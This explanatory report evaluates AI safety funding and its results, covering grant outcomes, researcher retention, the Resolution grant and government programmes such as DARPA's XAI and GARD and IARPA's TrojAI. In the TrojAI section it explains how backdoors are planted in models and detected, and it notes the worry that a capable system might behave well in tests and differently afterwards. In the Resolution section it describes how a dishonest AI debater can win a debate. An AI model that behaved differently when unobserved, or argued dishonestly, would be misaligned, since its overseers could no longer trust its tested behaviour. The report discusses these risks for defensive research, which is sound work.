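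Benja Fallenstein's $250,000 grant at MIRI was for mathematical models of "corrigible" agents, which don't resist correction, and of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Fallenstein later left, and MIRI turned mainly to warning the public and governments about advanced AI. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces a group that will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's. It includes Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, who all used to work at MIRI. Coefficient Giving funds the group through its grant to Resolution, although Todd had listed most work of this kind as below the foundation's bar.

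Veloso received $200,000 at Carnegie Mellon to make AI systems explain their decisions. In 2018 she left to lead AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Banks also need to explain automated decisions, so she could be counted as having stayed in safety research, but only if the field is defined broadly.

Webb, an economist at Stanford, received $76,318 to study the move to an AI economy. He later estimated which jobs AI would affect by comparing patents with descriptions of each job's tasks, and other economists have used his measure. This may well be a durable result, but the economic effects of AI fall outside ETO's definition of safety research.

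Roff received $136,918 for work on "meaningful human control" of weapons. In 2016 she and Richard Moyes wrote a briefing on the idea for diplomats at United Nations talks. She later worked at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which does defence research.

The biggest grant funded Bostrom's new centre, part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford closed in April 2024 after years of disputes with its philosophy faculty. Some of the institute's people and research continue elsewhere. The Governance of AI Program, which started at Oxford and had support from a later round of Future of Life Institute grants, became an independent think tank called GovAI before the closure.

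AI Impacts received $49,310. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. The project was then comparing the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It became better known for surveys that ask AI researchers when they expect machines to match people. In January 2024, more than seven years after the grant ran out, it published a survey of 2,778 researchers. Other donors had kept the project going.

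Of the eight people on FLI's list, Russell, Christiano and Evans clearly stayed in safety research, and Bostrom did if writing about advanced AI counts. But Christiano and Evans were already part of the safety community in 2015, and Russell was already arguing in public for this kind of research. The grants may have helped them, especially the younger two, but none of the eight is a clear case of FLI's money turning an academic from another field into a long-term safety researcher. A better candidate is Percy Liang at Stanford, who received $255,160 to work on detecting when AI systems fail. His group later built the Cybench hacking tests.

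### A later attempt to grade small grants

In 2021, the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere wrote a more systematic evaluation, "2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?" The fund is part of the effective altruism movement and makes small grants, many to individuals. AI safety is its largest area but not its only one. Sempere searched for public information about each grant and compared the result with what one might have expected.

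| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| *Total* | *23* | *$803,650* |

He left out another five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 (65%) did at least as well as expected. He knew little about the other six, so the share for all 23 could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Those six were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest, so over a third of the money went to grants whose outcomes he could not judge.

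Sempere's verdicts depend on what he expected of each grant. A grant for a few months of study counts as a success if the person studied, while an ambitious project could produce more and still count as a disappointment. But he counted failures and blanks as well as successes, which makes his review more useful than a funder's list of its best grants. The review covers only about two years after most of the grants, which is too short to tell whether the results lasted.

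### Counting who stayed

Measuring retention requires deciding which funded people to include, finding out what they are doing now, and judging whether it counts as safety work. Each step can change the result a lot.

The MATS training programme has a widely quoted retention figure of 80%. Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, explained in 2025 that staff had looked for the LinkedIn profiles and personal websites of the 292 alumni who finished before 2025. They found 242 of these alumni and judged that 193 were working on AI safety. That is 80% of the people they found but 66% of all the alumni. If everyone they couldn't find was also working on safety, the true share would be 83%. People who leave a field probably update their research websites less often, so the share among the missing 50 is likely to be below 80%.

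Looking people up is still better than sending them a questionnaire, because those who have changed careers have less reason to reply. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni, of whom 60 still work on safety and 40 have left. If 90% of those who stayed answer a survey but only 40% of those who left do, the organisers get 54 answers from the first group and 16 from the second. Even if everyone answers truthfully, they would report retention of 77% when it is really 60%.

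Even an exact count of participants still in the field wouldn't show how much MATS added, because they already wanted to work on AI safety and had passed a competitive selection. A fair test would compare them with applicants who were narrowly rejected. If 80% of participants and 60% of the rejected group were in the field three years later, the programme's effect would be about 20 percentage points.

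By Kidd's figures, 34% of the alumni still in safety were at non-profits, 27% were at companies, 18% were independent researchers, 15% were at universities and 6% were in government. Donors fund most independent researchers and much of the non-profit sector, so perhaps half of these alumni have stayed in the field only because other philanthropic money replaced their MATS funding. They count as retained, but many might have to leave if donations fell generally. Those at companies are less exposed, although their employers can move them to other work.

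Another 10% of the alumni were working to make AI more capable, though Kidd found few of them at frontier developers. For a donor, this is worse than losing alumni to a field like medicine, because people who use their training to speed up AI development may be doing what the donor wanted to prevent.

Doctoral fellowships take longer to judge because they can pay a student for several years. A count taken after three years may show little more than that students are still receiving their stipends. In 2018 Open Philanthropy chose seven doctoral students for its first class of AI fellows. One of them, Aditi Raghunathan, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon and studies how to make models more reliable. Another, Noam Brown, went to OpenAI and helped build the reasoning models that made chatbots much better at mathematics and programming. Both had very successful careers in AI, so a count of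 fellows who stayed in the field would include both. Under this report's definition of retention, Raghunathan counts, but Brown's work on reasoning models does not.

### Resolution

Finally, a person can stay in the field but leave a public post. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute until 2026, when he left to help found Resolution, a non-profit in Berkeley. Clark (2026) reported its launch, under the name Sequent, in *Import AI 461* that June. Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million, which the foundation calls its largest AI safety grant ever. That is about 24 times the total FLI gave its 37 projects.

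Resolution lists Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts as founders from the British institute. Pfau and Holness-Tofts came from its alignment team, and more researchers from that team have joined them. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, the institute's £30 million grant fund, according to the short MATS profile *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The other four founders came from Timaeus, the research group that regranters helped start. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had already left a tenured university post in mathematics to do alignment research.

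In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls the institute his favourite job so far and says he is leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to continue as an adviser. Resolution's launch announcement still described raising $100 million to $150 million as a goal, so its founders had committed themselves publicly before they could announce Coefficient Giving's grant. The grant alone doesn't explain why the institute lost its chief scientist, but it does let him hire on a scale that might draw others away. Resolution says it pays well above what non-profits and universities usually offer.

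The case for the grant is that companies may not do this research. Resolution is looking for theoretical reasons to expect that a system will stay safe in situations nobody can test in advance. It will study methods including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. If the truth is easier to defend than a lie, debate might let a person supervise systems that know more than the person does.

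In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving described how this can fail. At OpenAI he had hired Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, to run debates between people about physics problems. The judge hadn't seen the problem's context. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. When the honest debater said there must be a flaw, the other could ask where it was. Irving says researchers still have no good solution, and current AI systems can't keep up a debate long enough to show how serious the problem would be with much more capable ones.

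Irving thinks safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. If he is right, Resolution's theoretical work differs from what the companies would do themselves, so displacement is less of a worry. But its founders admit they don't know of any approach that is highly likely to work by itself. They are betting that several approaches together might work, with AI doing much of the research.

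The departures are a real loss for the British government. Irving started in a narrower technical job, but by the end he spent about 80% of his time advising broadly across the institute's research teams. In his first few days there, he helped word the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Officials can read Resolution's papers, but they can't call on its staff in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, so this may have nothing to do with the departures. The institute has over 100 technical staff and can presumably replace some of what it lost.

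Public research loses less because Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, except where a finding could be dangerous, and part of its grant is for supporting work elsewhere. The people who moved are still studying alignment, with far more money for computing. All three of the institute's named founders count as retained by the usual measure, though none still holds a public post.

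The grant's benefit to the field depends mostly on whom Resolution hires next. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If 60 people join and 45 would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere, the grant will have added 15 researchers to the field and moved 45 within it. Moving them could still be worthwhile if they do better work together, but it would not make the field larger.

Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money the field can use, and that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting some of them. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and it worries that this will reduce their opportunities. But its agent foundations team hopes to take interns and junior researchers later.

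The grant gives Resolution a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing it needs. Meeting those conditions would show that Resolution can grow, but it could do so by recruiting people who were already doing good safety research elsewhere. So far the clearest effect is a transfer of expertise from the British government to an American non-profit. The field will probably gain more time and money for a neglected line of research, but not yet many more people to do it.

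## What finished government programmes left behind

Five government research programmes on safe or trustworthy AI have closed or stopped taking applications. Government programmes usually have a closing date, after which officials spend the money on something else. It is often hard to say when a foundation's funding ended, because foundations can keep renewing a grant for as long as they like the results.

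| Programme | Funder | Years | Goal | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2017–2021 | AI that can explain its decisions to users | $73 million before the final year |
| TrojAI | IARPA | 2020 to about 2024 | Detecting sabotage hidden in AI models | Total unclear |
| GARD | DARPA | About 2020–2024 | Defences against doctored inputs | $10 million requested for the final year |
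| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | UKRI | 2020–2024 | Autonomous machines that people have good reason to trust | £33 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with Open Philanthropy | From 2023 | Strong evidence that a whole AI system is safe | $20 million planned |

IARPA is the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, and UKRI (UK Research and Innovation) is Britain's main public research funder. DARPA and IARPA want results that soldiers or analysts will eventually use. The defence agencies call it a transition when somebody outside a programme adopts one of its results.

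### Explainable AI

When DARPA planned XAI in 2015, the most accurate AI systems were usually the hardest to understand. A decision tree works through a series of simple questions, so anyone can follow how it reaches an answer. Deep networks were much better at recognising images, but nobody could follow how they reached their answers. DARPA wanted to give designers better compromises between accuracy and clarity, and to produce explanations that would help users as well as programmers. An intelligence analyst, for example, needs to know why the software has recommended investigating something.

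DARPA put $11.1 million into its explainable AI (XAI) programme in fiscal 2017. DARPA (2019) lists budgets of $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation. One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million.

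DARPA had planned to test the systems on common problems so it could compare them directly, but dropped the plan because it thought a variety of approaches and problems would be more valuable. Each team instead ran its own experiments with users, and the navy's evaluators graded the design of those experiments. About 12,700 people took part, 10,800 of them without supervision, often online. The experiments produced plenty of evidence about explanations but no ranking of the techniques.

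In July 2021 Turek, then the programme's manager, summed up the user studies in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But the explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could cancel out the benefit. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. Only asking users what they liked would therefore have led designers to overestimate how much the explanations helped.

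Some results contradicted DARPA's starting assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and clarity. A Berkeley team used a technique from explanation research to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right parts of a picture. Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains are modest and the benchmarks old, but they suggest that a designer doesn't always have to give up accuracy for clarity. The psychologists had hoped to build a computer model that would predict how well an explanation would work, but they produced only a description of the process.

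*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), from the Charles River team, describes training an agent to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed clever because it would head towards an enemy and turn off at the last moment. The researchers wanted to explain such moves by showing what the agent would have done in a slightly different situation. For instance, it might have kept going if the enemy hadn't been there.

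Druce and colleagues couldn't get sensible explanations of the agent's behaviour. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent rather than their explanation software. When they ran the game with fewer enemies, or with part of the board already covered, the agent's score collapsed even though the game was no harder. The agent had memorised good moves for situations it met in training and had no general rule for choosing between moves.

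They then tried other training methods and other games, and found the same weakness in varying degrees. When they trained agents to balance a pole and tested them from a much wider range of starting positions, one method kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in 92% of tests. The method they had used for Amidar did so in 82%. Few people would choose that method today, but the finding still applies because a high score can still hide memorisation.

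The team's final study had better results. People played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II and could decide when to let an AI helper control some of their troops. An earlier version had failed because the helper's behaviour was too complicated to explain in the hour or so available. With the simpler version, players who saw explanations got better at judging when the helper would do well, and scored higher. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of a significant improvement without the explanations. The players were experienced, and the explanations had to overcome their firm but wrong ideas about how game AI works.

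The most visible lasting result of XAI is a free software package, the Explainable AI Toolkit. Kitware, an American software company, built the first version through a one-year follow-on to the main programme. The Defense Department later gave the company $1.7 million to develop testing tools. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced another $2.2 million to continue work on the Explainable AI Toolkit and a second toolkit for testing how models perform under difficult conditions.

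The toolkit makes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2024) shows how a tester could use these maps to compare two object detectors. Kitware's undated web page *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* still offers the toolkit and credits money from DARPA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). The toolkit counts as a durable result because people have maintained it for years after DARPA's programme ended, though with more defence money.

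XAI also influenced DARPA's own spending. In 2018 the agency started Assured Autonomy, a programme on safety guarantees for machines that learn, which it called an outgrowth of XAI.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise XAI's influence in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They say the programme made explaining finished models mainstream, while models that people can understand directly became something of an afterthought. They think explaining finished models is contradictory, because an explanation simpler than the model leaves things out and may mislead, while one that matched the model exactly would mean the model was never a black box. In a review they cite of 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021, most systems gave shallow explanations, and interactive adaptation, the approach that most improved users' understanding, was the least used. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have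 experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes.

Some of this criticism blames DARPA for too much. Afroogh and colleagues say the programme funded techniques like LIME, which explains a decision by changing the input slightly and fitting a simple model to the results. But LIME was public before DARPA invited proposals in August 2016. They also note that European data protection law pushed companies towards explanations at about the same time. Models that people could understand directly were also one of the three strategies in Turek's slides.

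The critics accept that explanation tools are useful for finding faults in a model, which is close to how the Pentagon uses Kitware's toolkit. DARPA set out to help analysts and operators who weren't AI experts, but the software that survived mostly serves professional model testers.

### GARD

GARD addressed a different kind of AI failure. Faint noise added to a photograph, or a specially designed sticker on a real object, can cause an image-recognition system to make a mistake. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Turek's example of software that mistakes a tank for a school bus. According to DARPA's *GARD*, attacks kept getting stronger while requiring less knowledge of the target system. The agency said existing defences were weak partly because researchers had designed each one for a particular attack and hadn't tested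 it well.

Much of GARD's public output was therefore for testing. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released tools, data and teaching materials. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* lists some of them. The APRICOT dataset contains pictures of physical patches that can fool object detectors. Google Research contributed a self-study course. IBM already had the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, before GARD, but the DARPA official in charge said the programme "made it better". Two Six Technologies developed Armory, a testbed for large evaluations.

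In March 2024 Turek said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and had given some of its tools to the CDAO. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested no money for GARD in fiscal 2025 because the work was ending. DARPA doesn't appear to have published a final evaluation, so the main public judgement of the defences comes from Turek, an official at the agency that funded them.

The tools are easier to trace. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists the IBM toolbox, Armory and Kitware's explanation toolkit among the software for testing military AI. Those slides date from February 2024, when GARD was still funded, so they are evidence of a transition but not yet of a durable result. There is more evidence that the IBM toolbox has lasted. An open-source software foundation now maintains it, and JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes a selection of its methods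 that the Pentagon's testing programme has packaged for its own users. Armory may also have lasted, but its inclusion in a 2024 list isn't enough to show it.

### TrojAI

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in an AI model. The model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain pattern in a picture or phrase in a text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives the example of software that watches a network for intruders. An attacker who had tampered with the software's training data could get past it by including the trigger in their traffic. Safety researchers also worry that a capable system might behave well during tests and differently afterwards without anyone having planned it.

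IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The agency wanted detectors that could inspect a finished model, because many organisations buy or download their models and never see the training data.

IARPA also set up a much stricter test than XAI had. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, worked with other laboratories to prepare collections of clean and sabotaged models. Research teams could practise on some of these, then submitted their detectors as self-contained software for evaluators to run on models the teams had never seen. A public leaderboard showed the results. This setup made it hard for a team to succeed by choosing a convenient test or leaving out its failures.

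One of the main scores is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen sabotaged model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, while one that guesses scores 0.5.

The teams settled on two kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is quick because it doesn't require running the model, and it works best on small models when there are similar ones for comparison. In a large model, the traces of a trojan are too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. If it finds a small change to the input that reliably produces the same wrong answer, the model is suspect. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models got bigger.

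Both kinds of detector produced false alarms, partly because a model can learn something like a trojan by accident. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues see some benefit in this overlap, because methods for finding sabotage can also find ordinary safety flaws.

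Leaderboard scores could overstate how well the detectors worked. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1, but every trigger in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely between detectors, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

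Twelve models are too few to say exactly how much worse the detectors were. The drop wasn't universal, since the evaluators found no sign in a question-answering round that detectors depended on highly reliable triggers. But a real attacker might settle for a trigger that works half the time, and a perfect score didn't guarantee that a detector would catch it.

Throughout the programme, teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round, and a method that worked on images needed substantial changes before it worked on text. Many detectors worked well on a new model design but poorly when the evaluators changed how long or how fast they trained the model. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team, which gives some support for funding different approaches.

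IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 and added the task of removing detected trojans. Teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning the inputs, and retraining the model to forget the trigger. Two retraining methods weakened trojans well while keeping the model accurate. But Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

Their harshest judgement is that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". There are far too many possible texts to search, and the trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. This is hard to reconcile with four perfect scores on language models, and with their finding that simple measurements of a language model's internal activity can detect trojans effectively. Scale and subtlety probably explain the difference. The programme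 didn't cover models with more than about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the leading models are much larger.

The report's lead author managed TrojAI for IARPA, so it isn't an independent evaluation. He and his colleagues conclude that the programme achieved its core objectives. The rest of the report is more believable because so much of it is unfavourable to the programme. No other programme in the table seems to have published anything as frank or detailed.

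The part of TrojAI still in use is mainly its data. IARPA attracted less outside participation than it had hoped, but Reese and colleagues say researchers around the world have developed new methods with the programme's datasets. One early user was a Carnegie Mellon team in DARPA's XAI programme. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the team's tool was better at spotting sabotaged models than the automated systems of the time. The team also found that someone other than the original saboteur could exploit a trojan, because an attacker didn't need the exact trigger. It is harder to find evidence that anyone relies on TrojAI's detectors to check models before deploying them.

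### Two civilian programmes

The NSF and UKRI paid mostly for university research and had no single customer in mind. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme asked applicants to state precisely what safety meant for a complete system and to support their claims with proofs or experiments. Its first 11 awards, made in 2023, averaged just under $1 million and used $10.9 million of the planned $20 million. It is less clear what the other $9 million paid for. The NSF has since archived the call for proposals, and there is no obvious successor under the same name.

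Research can continue after a funding call is archived. Grants of this kind usually last three or four years, so the earliest projects are only now finishing. Their results will be hard to judge because each researcher reports on their own grant and nobody runs the results through a common test. In a few years, the NSF could pay someone to check which of the methods other people are using. Otherwise, the evidence will be the usual publications, which are a poor guide to whether anyone has built a safer system.

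Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme was broader. From 2020, UKRI spent £33 million on a central hub, led by the University of Southampton with Nottingham and King's College London, and on research groups at other universities. Engineers and computer scientists worked with lawyers and social scientists on drones, robots and other machines that act without constant human control. Their subjects included security, regulation and why people trust or distrust machines. Much of this fits ETO's wide definition of safety research.

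The programme's clearest legacy is Responsible AI UK, a new network that UKRI funded with £31 million in 2023. Southampton also leads this network, under the same director, Gopal Ramchurn, which kept experienced people and university partnerships together with almost as much money as before. The new funding is good evidence that UKRI was satisfied, but much weaker evidence of whether companies or regulators use the research. UKRI doesn't appear to have published a final evaluation that would show whether they do.

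### What lasted as the technology changed

The results that have lasted best are two tools for testing other people's models, Kitware's explanation toolkit and the IBM toolbox. Both work with many different image-recognition systems, so they stay useful when a better one appears. They also had a buyer in the CDAO, which needs to check the computer vision that the armed forces are adopting and has kept paying for that work while public attention has moved to chatbots.

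Datasets last in a more limited way. They cost almost nothing to keep online, and researchers can still use them to compare new methods with older ones. But researchers can't use a collection of sabotaged image classifiers from 2020 to tell whether a detector would work on a current chatbot. Detection methods became outdated even sooner, because the teams had adjusted them so closely to particular models.

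It is hardest to assess whether the teams lasted. Kitware and the leaders of the British hub continued to work on the subject, though with new public money. The agencies don't seem to have published any count of how many of the hundreds of other researchers were still working on AI safety several years later. MATS did try to trace its alumni, though its figure has weaknesses.

All of these programmes except the NSF's started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. XAI had finished by then, so it couldn't have studied ChatGPT however well it was managed. It funded work on image classifiers, game-playing agents and other systems of the late 2010s. GARD's best-known work was also on images, but by the time the programme closed, many attackers had already turned to chatbots, which they could often manipulate with ordinary sentences.

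TrojAI is the best case for judging how a change in technology affects a programme, because it ran both before and after large language models became available to outside researchers. Its early rounds concentrated on images. Outside researchers couldn't examine the internals of leading language models until companies began releasing them, and TrojAI could work on large ones only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. If IARPA had ended the programme in 2022, it would have missed these models altogether, but the extension gave the teams time for introductory work on them. TrojAI then finished just before reasoning models and AI agents spread widely, and Reese and colleagues write that the end felt too soon. They expected other DARPA and IARPA programmes to take over some of the work.

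A longer contract wouldn't necessarily have solved this, because teams with guaranteed money might have kept improving detectors for image classifiers, where they already had good results. The 2022 extension was useful because IARPA changed the task as well as the end date. For technology that changes this quickly, short phases with a real chance to drop the original question seem better than a fixed five-year plan or a permanent programme.

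Testing is different because its value depends on somebody continuing it. NIST's sealed tests were TrojAI's best feature, and new kinds of model made them more necessary. They also became more expensive, since the evaluators had to prepare a large and varied set of sabotaged models for each round, and language models cost much more to train. When a programme closes, its sponsor has little reason to keep paying for the tests. A permanent testing group could add new models every year as research contracts started and ended, though it would need its own budget.

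Maintaining a finished tool costs much less than developing one. The two contracts that supported Kitware's work after XAI total $3.9 million, and they also paid for other tools. That total is about a twentieth of what DARPA had budgeted or requested for the research before its final year. Kitware got the money because the CDAO happened to want such software. A tool could easily fall out of use, even if it worked, when no agency is yet responsible for the problem it addresses, such as checking a downloaded language model for sabotage.

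## How much research the money added

Between 2019 and 2026, the number of AI safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) grew about a hundredfold, and earmarked funding also grew a great deal. An evaluator can't tell from a count of papers how much of the new research depended on that funding, because this requires estimating what researchers would have written without it.

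### Safety papers at the main conferences

Of the 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 on, a 2026 count classified 2,328 (4.2%) as safety research.

| Conference year | Safety research as a share of all papers | Papers on safety | Papers on any subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
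| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, but this explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 of them instead of 999.

The number rose most sharply in 2024, when it nearly quadrupled. Papers for that year's conferences were due by May 2024, so most of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2024, and all of its $351 million for 2025, came too late to pay for them. Earlier grants may have paid to train some of the authors. But the timing fits better with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and, a few months later, of language models that anyone could download.

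A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four groups: AI safety (misaligned or dangerous advanced systems), truthfulness, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. The two largest were interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457.

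The boundaries between these groups are fuzzy, and because safety papers are rare, even a low error rate could distort the total. Wrongly labelling 1% of the other papers as safety research would have added more than 500 false entries. In 2019, the model labelled only nine papers as safety research, so its false-positive rate that year was at most about 0.3%. At that rate, the 2026 count would include about 40 mistakes. The rate may have risen since 2019, because many more abstracts now mention alignment or harmful outputs, whatever the paper is mainly about.

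The count also excludes work that researchers never submitted to these conferences or that the conferences rejected. Much safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. AI control, which Coefficient Giving lists among its successes, accounts for just nine of the 2,328 papers.

### Who was behind the growth

The people who made the count also searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's employer, a note of thanks or only a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve in full had a link to a name on the list.

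In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 retrievable papers did. The linked papers' part of the growth is therefore:

(150 − 5) ÷ (954 − 9) = 145 ÷ 945 = 15%

The search probably missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the figure from 15% to about 17%. But even a complete search would give a poor measure of how much research the money added. The true figure could be lower or higher.

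The money could have added fewer than the 600 linked papers because the list includes companies. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers over the whole period, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Some papers have authors from more than one of these companies, but company researchers clearly contributed to a large part of the 600. Their employers pay their salaries, so foundation funding isn't needed to explain why they published. Other linked papers did have grants but would have appeared anyway. Open Philanthropy suspected this of some projects in the 2015 programme.

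The true figure could be higher because the list concentrates on safety organisations. A professor with an NSF grant for trustworthy AI may count as having no link, even though a government earmarked the money. Funded research may also have drawn in people who never received a grant. A student who reads about interpretability on a blog and publishes a paper on it from an ordinary university department would count as unfunded growth.

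Two hypothetical cases, both consistent with the same record of names, show how much the estimate can vary. If two thirds of the 145 papers would have appeared anyway, the money added about 48, or 5% of the growth. If all 145 depended on the money, and funded research also inspired a quarter of the 800 added papers with no link to the money, it added 345, or 37%.

The linked share of safety papers fell from 56% to 16%, and the fall has the same ambiguity. Outsiders could have become interested for their own reasons, or the funding could have built a field that no longer depends on one foundation, as a field-building funder would hope. Tracing which earlier papers the unlinked authors built on would help, though courtesy citations would make the answer less clear.

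Acknowledgements are an even less complete guide to who paid. Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy's lead isn't surprising, because it is the field's largest foundation. But most of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants had ended before 2019, so the count excludes the 43 papers their holders had published by the halfway point.

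General support for an organisation is also easy to miss. MATS led 48 of the safety papers, more than any other organisation, and its participants may thank MATS without naming the foundations that fund it. Dividing Open Philanthropy's $304.5 million of technical safety grants up to 2024 by 120 papers gives about $2.5 million each, which greatly overstates the cost of a paper because the grants also paid for training, software and research published elsewhere, and some grantees didn't mention the foundation.

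### A hundred times as many papers

ETO has counted safety research far more broadly. Its latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 English-language safety articles with at least one American author, or 21% of the world total. This implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, compared with the 585 safety papers the conferences accepted in those six years.

Part of the difference comes from ETO's broad definition, which even includes training for people who use AI systems. In the conference count, research on bias and explanations falls under other categories. But ETO also searches a far larger literature, which may well matter more than the definition.

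An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, allows a rough check. It reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, which implies roughly 2.25 million AI articles. The three conferences accepted 22,661 papers from 2019 to 2023, and 0.9% were about safety. So ETO searched about a hundred times as many articles and found about twice the share of safety research. The comparison isn't exact, because the periods differ by a year and the general literature may cover a different mix of subjects from the leading conferences.

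The field can look very different depending on which of the two counts is used. In ETO's ranking of companies by number of safety articles, Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is eighth with 93, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. ETO's definition of safety research includes studies of whether a car's vision system fails in fog, which Bosch has good reasons to do. Someone evaluating grants for research on controlling very capable AI would want to exclude those studies.

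ETO's method also adds some uncertainty. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, for marking articles as safety research or as something else. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time and used them to label a larger set of articles, on which ETO trained its classifier. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that readers should treat its totals as estimates.

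An evaluator who subtracted one edition of ETO's article counts from another to find the effect of a new programme could easily be measuring a change in ETO's data or method instead. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the American share at 40% of about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022. The next edition put it at 30% of 45,000, or about 13,500 articles. The latest edition counts only 11,829 American articles, although ETO also reports that annual American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Replacing 2018 with a much busier 2024 should have raised the six-year total. ETO must have changed its data or its method, or it has affiliations for fewer articles than before.

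### When the label changes and the work doesn't

All these counts depend on how researchers describe their work, and funding can change how they describe it. If a group adds "safe" or "aligned" to the abstract of a paper it would have written anyway, the count of safety papers rises and the programme looks more productive than it was.

Older counts of safety research relied on keywords. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for terms from areas such as fairness, explanation and value alignment, adjusting their searches until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. They found a significant increase in safety research since 2015, the year of the first philanthropic grants, but most of the growth was in explanation and interpretability.

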